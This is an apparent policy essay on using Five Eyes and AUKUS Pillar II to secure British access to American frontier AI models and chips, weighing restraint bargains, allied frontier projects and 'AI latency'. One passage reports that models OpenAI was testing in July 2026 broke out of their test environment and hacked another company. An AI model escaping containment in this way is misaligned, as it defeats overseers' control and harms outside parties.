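# Five Eyes and AUKUS Pillar II as models for British access to American frontier AI

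## Britain's access to American frontier AI and the proposal to secure it

The United Kingdom gets its most capable artificial intelligence (AI) from American companies, on terms that those companies set and the American government can override. No treaty entitles Britain to this access. But the United States has long given Britain secret intelligence and advanced defence technology that it shares with very few countries. It shares the intelligence through the Five Eyes partnership and the technology through AUKUS, the pact that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in 2021. The proposal is to use these channels to supply Britain with the best AI models and the chips needed to run them. The open questions are whether the two governments could adapt the channels to AI, and whether the arrangement would hold once an American administration had a reason to break it.

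In one version of the proposal, Britain would agree not to build its own frontier AI in return for guaranteed access to American models.

### What there is to share

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train it by using a very large number of chips to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model can write, reason and program well. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's help or consent, so developers guard them closely.

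Compute means the specialised chips used for AI and the data centres that house them. Training a model uses an enormous amount of compute over weeks or months. Inference, which is running the finished model to answer requests, uses far less per request but continues for as long as the model is in use. A country that trains no models still needs plenty of compute, at home or abroad, if its hospitals, banks and armed forces come to rely on AI.

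Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run, but the leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed and sell access through an API, a connection over which a customer's software sends requests to the model. When a British firm uses a closed model this way, the model runs in a data centre operated by the developer or a cloud partner, and the firm receives the answers but never the weights. The provider can slow the service, change the model or close the account, and a government with authority over the provider can order it to do any of these. If relations sour, an ally keeps the intelligence reports it has already received, but an ally that relies on an API can lose access to the model and be left with only its past answers.

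A country without a leading AI developer can buy access to closed models or run open-weight ones, which have generally trailed the best closed models and still need chips that American companies mostly design. Britain is in this position even though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Google owns DeepMind, so decisions about who gets its models rest with an American parent under American law. That is presumably why an October 2026 report in The Indian Express described Britain as home to no major AI developer.

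### How Britain gets access now

British companies, individuals and government mostly get American AI by buying it commercially, as Americans do. When the government signed a memorandum with OpenAI in July 2025, it was already using ChatGPT to power several tools in Humphrey, its AI assistant for civil servants, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government signs partnership with OpenAI*. Another OpenAI model sorted the public's responses to government consultations. These customers get only what developers choose to sell to everyone, which is enough as long as that includes the developers' best models.

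In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, judged the cyber abilities of its new model, Mythos Preview, too risky for public release and offered it to only about 40 companies and organisations. OpenAI released a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, under a tiered scheme in which applicants must pass vetting. Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, admitted some British organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that Anthropic's regional head had promised the model to British financial institutions within days. It seems to have taken longer, since TechRadar's *‘AI is changing cyber security fast'* later described the telecoms company BT as the first British firm to join.

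OpenAI's handling of its own cyber model is more relevant to the proposal. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that within about a week of the launch, the company had begun briefing the Five Eyes governments to get them vetted and signed up. So OpenAI used an existing list of trusted allies to decide which foreign governments to approach early. Membership got Britain the briefing but not the model, since even American agencies had to go through the same vetting as commercial customers.

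Orders from Washington can disrupt both commercial service and vetted programmes. In June 2026 an export-control directive barred everyone but American nationals from two Anthropic models, and the administration lifted it less than three weeks later (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, also receives some models for testing before their public release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. This work has earned it a strong reputation. It was the only government organisation outside the United States to get Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI also benefits from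 a budget roughly eight times that of its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

However, testing access only lets AISI's scientists probe a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Hospitals and ministries cannot use it to run their work. It also depends on goodwill because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. By their account, AISI had to wait 17 days in the autumn of 2026 after the White House asked developers to hold new models back from it. The administration then reversed that request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

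### From the 2023 pledge to the 2024 partnership

AISI's access began with the speech that Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, gave to open London Tech Week on 12 June 2023. He pledged £100 million for an expert taskforce on AI safety and said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes" (Sunak, 2023, *PM London Tech Week speech*).

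Under that wording, a developer could offer either early access, which presumably means access before release, or priority access, which might mean only a place near the front of the queue. The access was for research and safety, which excludes using a model to run a public service or plan a military operation. The promise came from three companies, and Sunak did not present the American government as a party to it.

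Days before the speech, Sunak and President Biden announced *The Atlantic Declaration*, an economic partnership in which the US and UK governments agreed to accelerate cooperation on AI, with a focus on developing it safely. The United States also agreed to send high-level representatives to the AI safety summit that Britain was planning. The declaration's passage on AI covers risk, evaluation and international forums, but does not mention British access to American models.

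Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and that month the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute. The British institute replaced Sunak's taskforce and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. On 1 April 2024 Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding between the institutes that took effect immediately, according to the UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024).

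The official summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), lists the institutes' intentions, which were to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, carry out at least one joint test, work together on technical research and explore staff exchanges. They also intended to share information across all their activities, subject to national laws and regulations, and to contracts. The condition about contracts probably matters a good deal. If a developer lends a model to the American institute on confidential terms, the institute cannot pass it to London unless the developer agrees.

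*Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, a one-sentence notice from the UK AI Safety Institute, lists sharing "model access" among the things the two bodies had agreed to do. The official summary of the memorandum does not mention model access, but the full text may, since the summary covers only the key elements. The joint test that the summary does mention was to use a publicly accessible model, which requires no privileged access.

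Practice followed the narrower reading, at least in the first case on record. Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet directly to the British institute before releasing it in June 2024. After testing it, the institute shared the results with its American colleagues under the memorandum, as MeriTalk reported.

The American institute soon needed British findings less. Later in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and it has since signed up Google, Microsoft and xAI, so that every major American developer takes part, according to Tom's Hardware. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The American government now has its own institute for testing frontier models, which it lacked when Sunak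 made his speech, with agreements covering the same developers. An administration that wants its own staff to examine models first can ask for that.

### Five Eyes and AUKUS

Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew from the UKUSA Agreement, which the United States and the United Kingdom signed in March 1946 to continue their wartime codebreaking alliance. The other three countries joined over the following decade. The members divide up the work of intercepting and analysing foreign communications and share what they learn, so each knows far more than it could find out alone.

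Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States formed AUKUS in September 2021. It has two parts, known as pillars. Under Pillar I, the American and British governments are helping Australia acquire conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. Under Pillar II, the three countries develop other advanced military technology together, including AI and autonomous systems, and try to remove the legal barriers between their defence industries. Proposals to use AUKUS as a model for sharing frontier AI refer to Pillar II.

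### Restraint and its price

Restraint, in this debate, is a British undertaking not to train frontier models, or not to train any above a set limit, most naturally a limit on training compute. Britain could still test models, build products on them and run them in its own data centres. People who want such an undertaking usually worry about a race, in which each additional developer near the frontier gives the others a reason to hurry and skimp on safety, and creates another set of dangerous weights that could be stolen. But a country that agrees to this gives up the option of falling back on a developer of its own if a foreign supplier cuts it off, and would have to ask for the supply back. Compensation is meant to make up for that loss. The strongest form under discussion is access parity, a guarantee that British users get the same models as American users, at the same time and on the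 same terms. A guaranteed supply of chips might go with it.

### Where opinion divides

People who have thought about the proposal disagree on four questions, and a person can be optimistic about one and pessimistic about another.

One question is whether Five Eyes and Pillar II suit frontier AI. Governments built Five Eyes to pass intelligence between their agencies, and Pillar II to let their defence industries work on the same projects. A frontier model belongs to a private company, is replaced by a newer one within months, and needs a data centre to run. Those who favour extending the two arrangements reply that vetted people and secure systems are the hard part, and that these already exist. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to use Five Eyes for sensitive reporting on AI security, according to the joint statement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, but that agreement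 covers information about AI rather than the use of models.

Events in the autumn of 2026 gave evidence both for and against Washington's reliability. In the same month that the White House was asking developers to keep new models from AISI, Andy Burnham, the British Prime Minister, was preparing to announce a defence partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said in October that he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest models, The Indian Express reported, but he added that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

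Even if access never lapses, relying on American AI may reduce Britain's freedom to set its own policy. A government whose public services and armed forces run on American models has a motive to avoid quarrels with Washington, whether about taxing technology companies, regulating them or going to war. The two governments already disagree about AI. Burnham wants the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to sign a compact on keeping AI under human control, while President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, as the Associated Press noted. Britain's long reliance on American intelligence and the Trident missile system offers some evidence of whether dependence would make a prime minister drop a cause like that.

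The last dispute is over whether Britain would gain anything by promising not to train frontier models. A promise is worth more when the other side fears what it rules out, and it is not obvious that anyone in Washington fears a British frontier developer. The British government has also shown little interest in making the offer. None of the four guardrails that Burnham put forward in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 1 December 2026, would oblige a country to refrain from training frontier models. Defenders can answer that Britain might have more to offer than it seems, because it has the researchers and the testing institute, and because a promise from one capable country could make it easier to ask the same of others.

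## The case for extending alliance channels to frontier AI

*Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026), a report on Australia for a Sydney think tank, makes the fullest case for obtaining frontier AI through an alliance. Australia is a fair stand-in for Britain because, like Britain, it belongs to Five Eyes and AUKUS and has no frontier developer. Merchant argues that a country in this position will depend on the United States whatever it does, so it should settle the terms while it has something to offer. Other writers have made parts of the argument for Britain, or for American allies in general.

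### Why not build instead

By Merchant's count, the United States and China together released 73 cutting-edge AI models in 2024, and the rest of the world released 13. They also host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, but she rules out China as a supplier for the most important uses because of the security risk, which leaves only the United States.

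Some Australians want their government to spend A$4.5–5 billion over five years on publicly owned "AI factories". Merchant compares this with one estimate that frontier development costs around US$500 billion, and argues that the smaller sum would buy nothing of strategic use. If Washington restricted access to American models, a lagging Australian model would be too weak to replace them, and if access stayed open, importing would be cheaper. France and Canada have invested heavily in their national developers, Mistral and Cohere, but she says both companies are falling further behind and turning towards business customers. She also argues against relying on a new kind of AI that needs less compute, because such a method would probably work better with more compute too, and it might arrive after other countries had already taken the gains.

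Her dilemma is slightly too simple. A lagging model may be no use to a bank whose attackers have a better one, but a hospital that uses AI to summarise notes would much rather have last year's model than none. Her argument is strongest for contests such as cyber defence, where a model needs to be about as good as the other side's. Those contests are getting harder. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described tests in which AI models tried to break into a mock corporate network. The best public models could carry out over half of the attack, at about £65 per attempt. Eighteen months earlier, the best ones had barely got started.

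Merchant argues that domestically owned data centres would not end Australia's dependence either, because they would run on American-designed chips. Australia would pay more to rely on an American chip supplier instead of an American cloud company.

All of this applies to Britain almost unchanged. Britain has more AI talent than Australia, but it is also short of capital and compute, which Merchant thinks are harder for a government to fix than a shortage of talent. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) reports that Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski think competing head-to-head with the United States and China is all but impossible. Their white paper on British access has not been peer reviewed.

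### What the ally would ask for

Merchant wants unrestricted access from the United States to the most capable models, equal to what Americans get at home. Merchant also wants a reliable American supply of inference inside Australia for sensitive work, including the special facilities that governments need to handle secrets.

"Without restriction" and "at parity" used to mean much the same thing, but they no longer do. Anthropic and OpenAI both limit their strongest cyber models to selected users, so most Americans cannot use them either. For such models, parity may be the most an ally can ask. It would put a British bank in the same queue as an American bank, under the same vetting. That would still be worth having, since Australian organisations got Mythos Preview only when Anthropic widened a programme it had opened mainly to Americans.

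Inference can be hard to secure even when it runs at home. Amazon Web Services will run the A$2 billion Top Secret cloud that Australia expects to begin using in 2027. The arrangement meets Australian security rules, but the company is subject to American law, so the US government could order it to limit the service. Merchant thinks Australia could resist such an order through its contracts and its jurisdiction over the company's local operations, though she does not guarantee that it would succeed.

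Woodward and Rogoyski advise Britain to concentrate on deploying frontier AI locally, as protection against a "foreign kill switch". If Merchant is right about jurisdiction, the amount of protection depends on who runs the local system. A British operator with its own copy of the weights could keep using its model after a cut-off, although the model would slowly go out of date, while a British data centre under American management might have to switch off.

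### Negotiating with Washington and the companies

Merchant would have Australia negotiate with the American government, the AI laboratories and the data-centre companies at the same time.

She wants the government to seek a Technology Prosperity Deal, an agreement on advanced technology like those Washington has signed with Britain, Japan and South Korea. She wants it to name access to frontier AI as a priority and exempt Australia from export controls on models. She also wants it kept apart from trade talks, because Washington was able to suspend the British deal over unrelated trade issues. Britain accepted the link between technology and trade early on. The general terms of its trade deal with the United States mentioned a technology partnership, and the resulting agreement became a strategic pillar of the trade deal, according to BritishAmerican Business' *The US UK Technology Prosperity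 Deal*.

Merchant's precedent for the exemption is AUKUS. The United States certified that Australia's export controls were comparable to its own, which opened the way to defence trade without individual licences, and Britain received the same certification. Merchant would extend this arrangement to AI models, so that Washington treated Australia as inside its export perimeter.

The precedent is useful if Washington is worried about leakage. Certification is a judgement that an ally will not let sensitive technology reach an adversary, and an ally that can be trusted with submarine technology can probably be trusted with access to a model. The precedent is less useful if an administration wants to keep a capability for Americans or use access as leverage in another dispute. It also comes from the State Department, which controls defence articles, whereas the Commerce Department issued the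 order that restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, so Britain would need a new exemption.

Even then, companies would have to be able to apply the exemption. When the June order arrived, Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everybody. An exemption for Britain would not have helped that month unless the company could also identify its British users.

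Merchant wants the laboratories to give government new models on time and at full capability, including on classified systems, without unreasonable limits on use. She wants private customers to get the same models as Americans, with no lower priority and with a ceiling on prices. Britain is ahead of Australia here because its memoranda with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each commit the company to deploying AI within government, whereas Australia's only memorandum with a laboratory covers matters such as safety research and economic data. But she finds that the British agreements only partly deal with secure government use and set no terms for the wider market.

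The data-centre companies want land, electricity and planning permission, which Australia can grant in return for commitments on capacity, continuity and price. Britain has least to trade here. Merchant herself says that high electricity costs and scarce land leave the United Kingdom unable to support data centres large enough for frontier training. Inference data centres can be smaller, so Britain could still ask for terms when a company applies to build one.

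Woodward and Rogoyski would prioritise the first of these negotiations, recommending that Britain seek access guarantees between governments rather than through commercial contracts. That makes sense after an episode in which the company was willing to serve its customers but its government forbade it. They also point out that some frontier laboratories depend on enormous continuing investment. A promise from Washington would not keep a model running if its developer ran out of money, so Britain also has reason to deal with several companies.

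### What the ally brings

Merchant calls the bargaining power of a close ally "cooperative leverage". In her scheme, an asset gives a country leverage if the AI industry needs it, cannot engineer around it and cannot easily get it elsewhere. A less friendly country would also need to be able to threaten to withhold the asset. She thinks such a threat from Australia would be incoherent, because American planners value Australian assets partly for their reliability. Her example is AUKUS. Australia hosts American forces and shares intelligence, and it got access to advanced defence technology without threatening to stop doing either.

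One objection is that Washington has no need to offer AI access in exchange for something it will get anyway. The theory is more persuasive for assets that do not exist yet. A planned plant at Wagerup in Western Australia would give Australia about 32% of the processed gallium, a metal used in chipmaking, that analysts expect from integrated suppliers outside China by 2028–29. A second plant at Pinjarra would raise the share to about 55%. Australia can discuss AI access before it commits money to the second plant, without presenting this as a threat. It has much less leverage over Pine Gap, the intelligence base it already hosts for the Americans, and Britain is in the same position with the intelligence it already shares.

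Merchant considers three possible sources of leverage: minerals, sites for training data centres, and model testing. Britain has no comparable position in minerals, and Merchant has already ruled out British land for data centres. Britain is stronger than Australia in testing. AISI has £66 million a year, roughly A$132 million, compared with A$7.5 million for its Australian counterpart, and British firms that test and certify AI earned about £1 billion in 2024.

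Merchant doubts that ordinary testing is scarce enough to bargain with, since ten governments now belong to the international network of testing institutes, but she thinks classified testing is scarce. To learn whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a military network, testers need secret intelligence about what adversaries can do, which Washington shares with very few countries. She therefore urges Australia to bring the Five Eyes institutes together on AI security before another member does, or before the United States decides to do the work alone. Britain is the most likely rival for the role, and its October agreement with Canada on sharing AI security reporting through Five Eyes looks like an early move.

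The Hoover Institution (2024) published a similar argument from the American side, calling for "coalition intelligence and defense" against AI threats because the talent, chips, tools and networks behind the frontier companies are spread around the world. A US administration that agreed would have its own reasons to keep supplying allies with frontier AI.

It is less clear that Washington rewards allies for being trustworthy. Chatham House, in its advice to middle powers on AI sovereignty, describes alignment with one superpower as a reasonable strategy, and its model is the United Arab Emirates. The UAE, which belongs to neither Five Eyes nor AUKUS, became the first international partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme, by offering capital and energy. In a negotiation over chips, Britain's long record of keeping American secrets may count for less than a Gulf state's ability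 to fund and power data centres.

Chatham House also advises countries to use their assets at the moment of alignment. Britain may have partly missed that moment. The United States Studies Centre, which published Merchant's report, notes that Britain broadly adopted American instincts on AI regulation at the expense of alignment with the European Union. If so, Britain made a concession that Washington wanted before securing any guarantee of access to models.

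### Access in return for restraint

None of this requires Britain to give anything up. In the other version of the proposal, Britain would get access in exchange for not building frontier AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) comes closest to a worked-out design for this exchange, and it borrows from nuclear arrangements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use nuclear material peacefully, and members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) may not export such material to countries that fail to comply with the agency's safeguards.

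He would apply the same rule to the most advanced AI chips. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell them in quantity only to countries that regulate frontier training to a common standard and keep track of their chips. Members could still train frontier models, but only with oversight. The supply would come from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies dominate chipmaking. An International AI Agency would set the standard and check compliance. It could use a registry tracking each chip from factory to disposal, random audits, and eventually chips that could confirm their own location. A country could not avoid the rules by stockpiling, because chips become outdated within a few years or even months.

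Under his second, more ambitious proposal, the United States, its allies and the leading companies would jointly pay for very large computing clusters on American soil and train frontier models there. If a pilot succeeded, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps in time only to the project. Belfield stresses that nobody would ban other developers, but they would have to make do with smaller models, or build on the project's, until the project moved to the next generation of chips and released the old ones. Users in member countries would access the finished models through an API, or a licensed body in each country would receive the weights and run the models. The international agency would monitor these bodies to prevent them from copying the weights or retraining a model into something dangerous.

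A British government that joined would give up an independent frontier programme in return for access, but not parity. Belfield expects Washington to make the main decisions, consult its partners and keep the greatest access for itself, much as it has with the F-35 fighter, which several allies helped to develop. He also notes that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but that the United States excluded them from its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

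No author or official appears to have explicitly proposed the restraint bargain for Britain. Belfield lists Britain as a partner that would bring AI talent and a trusted intelligence relationship, not as a country that Washington would reward for abstaining, and Merchant does not ask Australia to promise restraint. Under a bargain built from elements of Belfield's proposal, Britain could promise not to train above a set amount of compute, while Washington guaranteed models and chips and the international agency checked compliance.

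The agency could easily check Britain's side, because a frontier training run needs a huge cluster that is hard to hide. Checking the American side would be much harder. To know whether Britain was getting parity, an inspector would have to know which models American agencies and companies were using, including any that their developers had not announced.

Belfield compares his joint project with leaving frontier AI to private companies or to a single national project, and ranks it best for safety and legitimacy but last for feasibility. He thinks the allies have some leverage, since they could pool Dutch and East Asian chipmaking with British and Canadian talent in a project without the United States. But he calls this a second-best option, and doubts that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could risk it while they rely on American protection against China.

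### The bet on Washington

Supporters of these arrangements know that Washington could break them. Merchant writes that a signed agreement "is only as durable as the interest sustaining it". Chatham House calls alignment "a bet" that one superpower will stay both willing and able to provide access over the long term. *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (Giambertoni, 2026), a RAND study of American cooperation with Europe, describes European scepticism about depending on the United States as "neither irrational nor hostile".

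Merchant answers that Australia has already taken the risk, because it depends on American models and chips today on whatever terms the market and the alliance supply, and that an agreement could only improve those terms. She adds that agreements entangle the countries that sign them. A government that has publicly declared an ally valuable, and whose companies have built expensive data centres on the ally's territory, has more to lose by cutting the ally off than by cancelling a contract.

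Washington had publicly celebrated its technology partnership with Britain and suspended it anyway, which suggests that public praise does little to deter a suspension. But the White House's request that developers hold back new models from AISI lasted only weeks. Narayan, the AI minister, said a summit with King Charles III had brought ministers and technology executives together, and The Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for the change, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. A country with weaker connections might have waited longer. Still, Britain had to regain its testing access by persuasion, which the kind of agreement Merchant wants would be meant to make unnecessary.

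Woodward and Rogoyski argue that Washington has its own reason to keep its word. The possibility that the United States might deny others its GPS signal led Europe to fund its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, and they warn that unexplained limits on AI would invite the same costly duplication. The argument is awkward for them because they also think that a country like Britain cannot build frontier AI. A threat to build a rival system is more believable from a group of allies than from Britain alone.

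Chatham House recommends what it calls "informed dependence". A country should get the terms in writing, including the conditions under which either side may suspend them, and should keep enough expertise at home to evaluate foreign systems and to leave if circumstances change. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly want the government to add the loss of frontier AI to its national risk registers and write it into procurement terms. Leaving would require an alternative, however, and Merchant thinks a home-built model would lag too far behind to help. Woodward and Rogoyski think open-weight models would help only up to a point, and note that the United States has reportedly considered restricting Chinese ones at home. If it did, and asked its allies to follow, the same government would control both Britain's main supply and its fallback.

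## The case for keeping a British or allied alternative

Merchant and Chatham House accept that Washington might break an agreement, but still think its allies should sign one. Other writers think allies need an alternative that would keep working if the US refused access, but they disagree about what it should be. Some want allied countries to train a frontier model together. Some want Britain and its neighbours to be ready to build a weaker model quickly, and others would focus on using models that are close to the best.

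### A frontier model built by allies

The most detailed plan for an allied frontier project comes from a sceptic, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. His *Import Imperatives*, written before the June 2026 cut-off, advised middle powers (rich countries far smaller than the United States or China, such as Britain and Canada) to import frontier AI rather than build it. He wanted governments to negotiate national agreements with American developers instead of relying on ordinary API accounts.

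He ranked the dangers of importing AI by severity. Contracts that make it easy to change supplier protect against price rises. Buying inference from several countries and companies protects against a supplier that rations its service. He thought nothing could fully protect against a complete cut-off, because running a whole economy on domestic models and data centres would bankrupt a country before the emergency came. A country could still run its most sensitive security work on its own infrastructure, and keep a developer of somewhat weaker models, such as France's Mistral, as a fallback shared with European allies.

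In that essay he described a cut-off as a "nuclear option" that would wreck the exporter's own credibility. The American government then cut off its allies as a side effect of a domestic cybersecurity decision. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written within days, argued that a country needs its own frontier model at almost any cost if the best models confer a decisive advantage and Washington is as unreliable as it then looked. In that case, it argued, anything less is "sovereignty theatre". Leicht thinks the evidence for both conditions is growing.

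But he does not recommend starting. He offers the essay either as a plan or as a demonstration that it cannot be done, and near the end he writes that "none of this will happen". For now he falls back on access deals, which he calls "a decently hedged bet". He no longer believes that an importer's position can be made safe, but his practical advice has changed less than his opinion of Washington.

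He puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years. Merchant gives the same figure for a frontier attempt, probably drawn from this estimate.

| Item | Leicht's estimate, US$ billion |
|---|---|
| At least 3 million advanced chips, and data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Energy subsidies and other payments to keep voters and host regions on side | 80 |
| Staff, including compensation for the shares they forfeit | 65 |
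| Rented and requisitioned compute until the data centres open | 25 |
| Buying up existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity, power stations and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht says he is no expert on chips or data centres and that his numbers could be far out, though he trusts the order of magnitude. More than half of the money would go on hardware, and nearly a sixth on avoiding political conflict. He assumes the project would pay more than the big American companies do, because it would be new to building data centres and would have to outbid established buyers. In return, the participating governments would own the resulting company.

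Money alone would not be enough, because the alternative would still need American chips. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield": if Washington blocked the chips, the members would withhold things that American chipmakers need, such as Dutch lithography machines. He hopes that Nvidia, the main chip designer, would then lobby to keep the trade open. He admits that this is very risky. It would also use up the leverage that Merchant wants an ally to use for getting access.

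Leicht would begin an allied project with the European Union, Canada and Australia, and he thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea are unlikely to join reliably. He worries that Washington could offer Britain large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls to stay out. That is close to the restraint bargain, except that Washington makes the offer. It also suggests that Washington would have reason to reward British restraint when there is a serious allied project for Britain to leave.

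*Access is Not Safety*, a post by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey for Uppsala University, makes a more hopeful case for a multinational partnership. It begins with Sweden, which gained access to Anthropic's strongest cyber model along with other European countries in early June and lost it ten days later. Under the proposal, a few countries would pool chips, energy, researchers and data, share the costs and main decisions, and admit others as the institutions matured. Members would own the models, so the partnership could not cut off their access at a foreign government's order.

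Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's second reason for a partnership concerns safety. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked another company. Members of a partnership would have a say in how the developer trains, tests and contains its models, and in how fast it moves, which an access agreement does not give them. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey add that shared ownership would not make a developer cautious by default.

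Electricity has been an obstacle, because a frontier training run needed more power in one place than any European site could supply. Distributed training, in which data centres in different countries work on the same model, may remove this obstacle, but nobody has yet shown that the newest techniques work at the scale of the largest models. Even if they do, Europe would have only its existing chips to combine, which provide about a tenth of the AI compute operating in the United States.

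### Being ready to build one

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, think Europe cannot afford full independence. They cite an estimate that building a sovereign European digital industry, from infrastructure up, would take $300 billion and a decade of investment. They would settle for "AI latency", the ability to produce a good enough model quickly if foreign supply stopped. The term comes from nuclear strategy. Japan, for example, has no nuclear weapons but has the industry, engineers and separated plutonium to make them relatively quickly.

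Ward-Jackson and McBride's plan begins with a permanent laboratory that would practise adapting the best open-weight models and distilling them, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. The participating countries would share data and compute, and keep people at home who understand every stage of making a model. Government departments would buy some open-source systems and get used to changing supplier, so that they could do so in an emergency. For Britain, Ward-Jackson and McBride suggest building the laboratory out of AISI, the government's Incubator for AI, or both.

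Finally, the countries would agree beforehand on what counts as an emergency, such as a sudden export restriction or the loss of API access in a critical sector. Ward-Jackson and McBride want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. They fear that without such an agreement, governments would still be arguing when they needed the replacement.

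A recent commercial project gives an idea of what a small team can do. According to the *Thomson Technical Report*, the information company Thomson Reuters substantially improved two open-weight Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, in three months with at most three dozen engineers and scientists and 368 Nvidia chips. A model can lose old skills in such work while it learns new ones. According to Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach that could broaden access*, one of the best remedies was to train the model hard on the new tasks and then blend its weights with those of the original.

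Thomson Reuters is reporting on its own product, so the size of the improvement needs independent checking. If it is roughly right, Britain could easily afford to keep several such teams. But they would depend on others to keep releasing strong models, and this team started from Chinese ones. Without a good open-weight model to adapt, they would have to train from scratch, which takes far more compute.

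Latency is easier to combine with restraint than a frontier project would be. Japan keeps its nuclear capacity while remaining formally non-nuclear. Britain could similarly promise not to train models above a set limit while keeping the people and machines it would need to train larger ones later. American negotiators might therefore ask for limits on the laboratory too.

### Using models that are nearly as good

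RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary by three guest authors for the British defence institute, goes further in giving up on the frontier. They grant that some military uses may need the fastest model, but they think a model near the frontier is enough for the overwhelming majority of uses, such as in factories, hospitals and shipping, and that the gains come from fitting it into everyday work. They propose a British-Canadian partnership with a joint fund for defence AI, shared purchasing and standards, joint testing and wargames, and staff exchanges.

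This would make both countries better customers. It would protect them from a refusal only if the near-frontier models ran on systems they controlled, and the proposal does not cover where the models would come from. TechRadar's *After DSIT, Britain’s next AI test is sovereignty* addresses this gap, though it was written by the head of Prem AI, who has a commercial interest in the subject. His example is a hospital that stores every patient record in a British data centre but relies on a model that only its provider can operate.

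George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, wants the country to build its own models as well as use other people's. He thinks Britain is unlikely to match the largest laboratories' funding but can create smaller models that it owns, according to UA.News' *ATI head urges Britain to develop its own AI*, which cites an interview in The Guardian. He also considers reliance on Chinese systems a risk. Avoiding them would rule out the quickest route to a good British model.

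### What Britain is doing

The government's position is closest to latency and deployment. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech she gave as technology secretary, Kendall (2026) defined AI sovereignty as "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience" in national priorities. She said that Britain would keep using the best technology and welcoming foreign investment. She also said that a country gets leverage by becoming an indispensable partner to others, a view Merchant would share.

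The main instrument is Sovereign AI, a £500 million programme that she had launched earlier that month. It invests in British start-ups as a venture capital fund would. It also offers them quick visas and up to a million hours of chip time each on public supercomputers, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Many of its investments are not in general-purpose models. In November it joined a funding round for Fractile, a chip designer, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. The round raised more than £500 million, mostly from other investors, which made it as large as the whole programme.

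A £180 million procurement scheme within Sovereign AI comes closer to preparing for a refusal. Its first two contracts, which the Cabinet Office announced in *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* on 2 December 2026, are small. Arondite, a defence company, gets £3.1 million to let the armed forces switch between AI models from different suppliers without replacing the systems around them. Doubleword gets £2 million over 18 months to give government access to leading open-weight models on British infrastructure, and aims to halve the cost of running them. Another round was due to open on 7 December.

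Abroad, the government has signed statements of intent. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, of 12 November 2026, the two countries will explore cooperation on defence AI and on compute, including secure hosting for public services. Their testing bodies will also share methods. Norway has the clean energy that Britain lacks, so the cooperation on compute could matter. But the statement falls well short of the partnership that Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe, because it creates no legal obligations, commits no money and does not mention a joint model.

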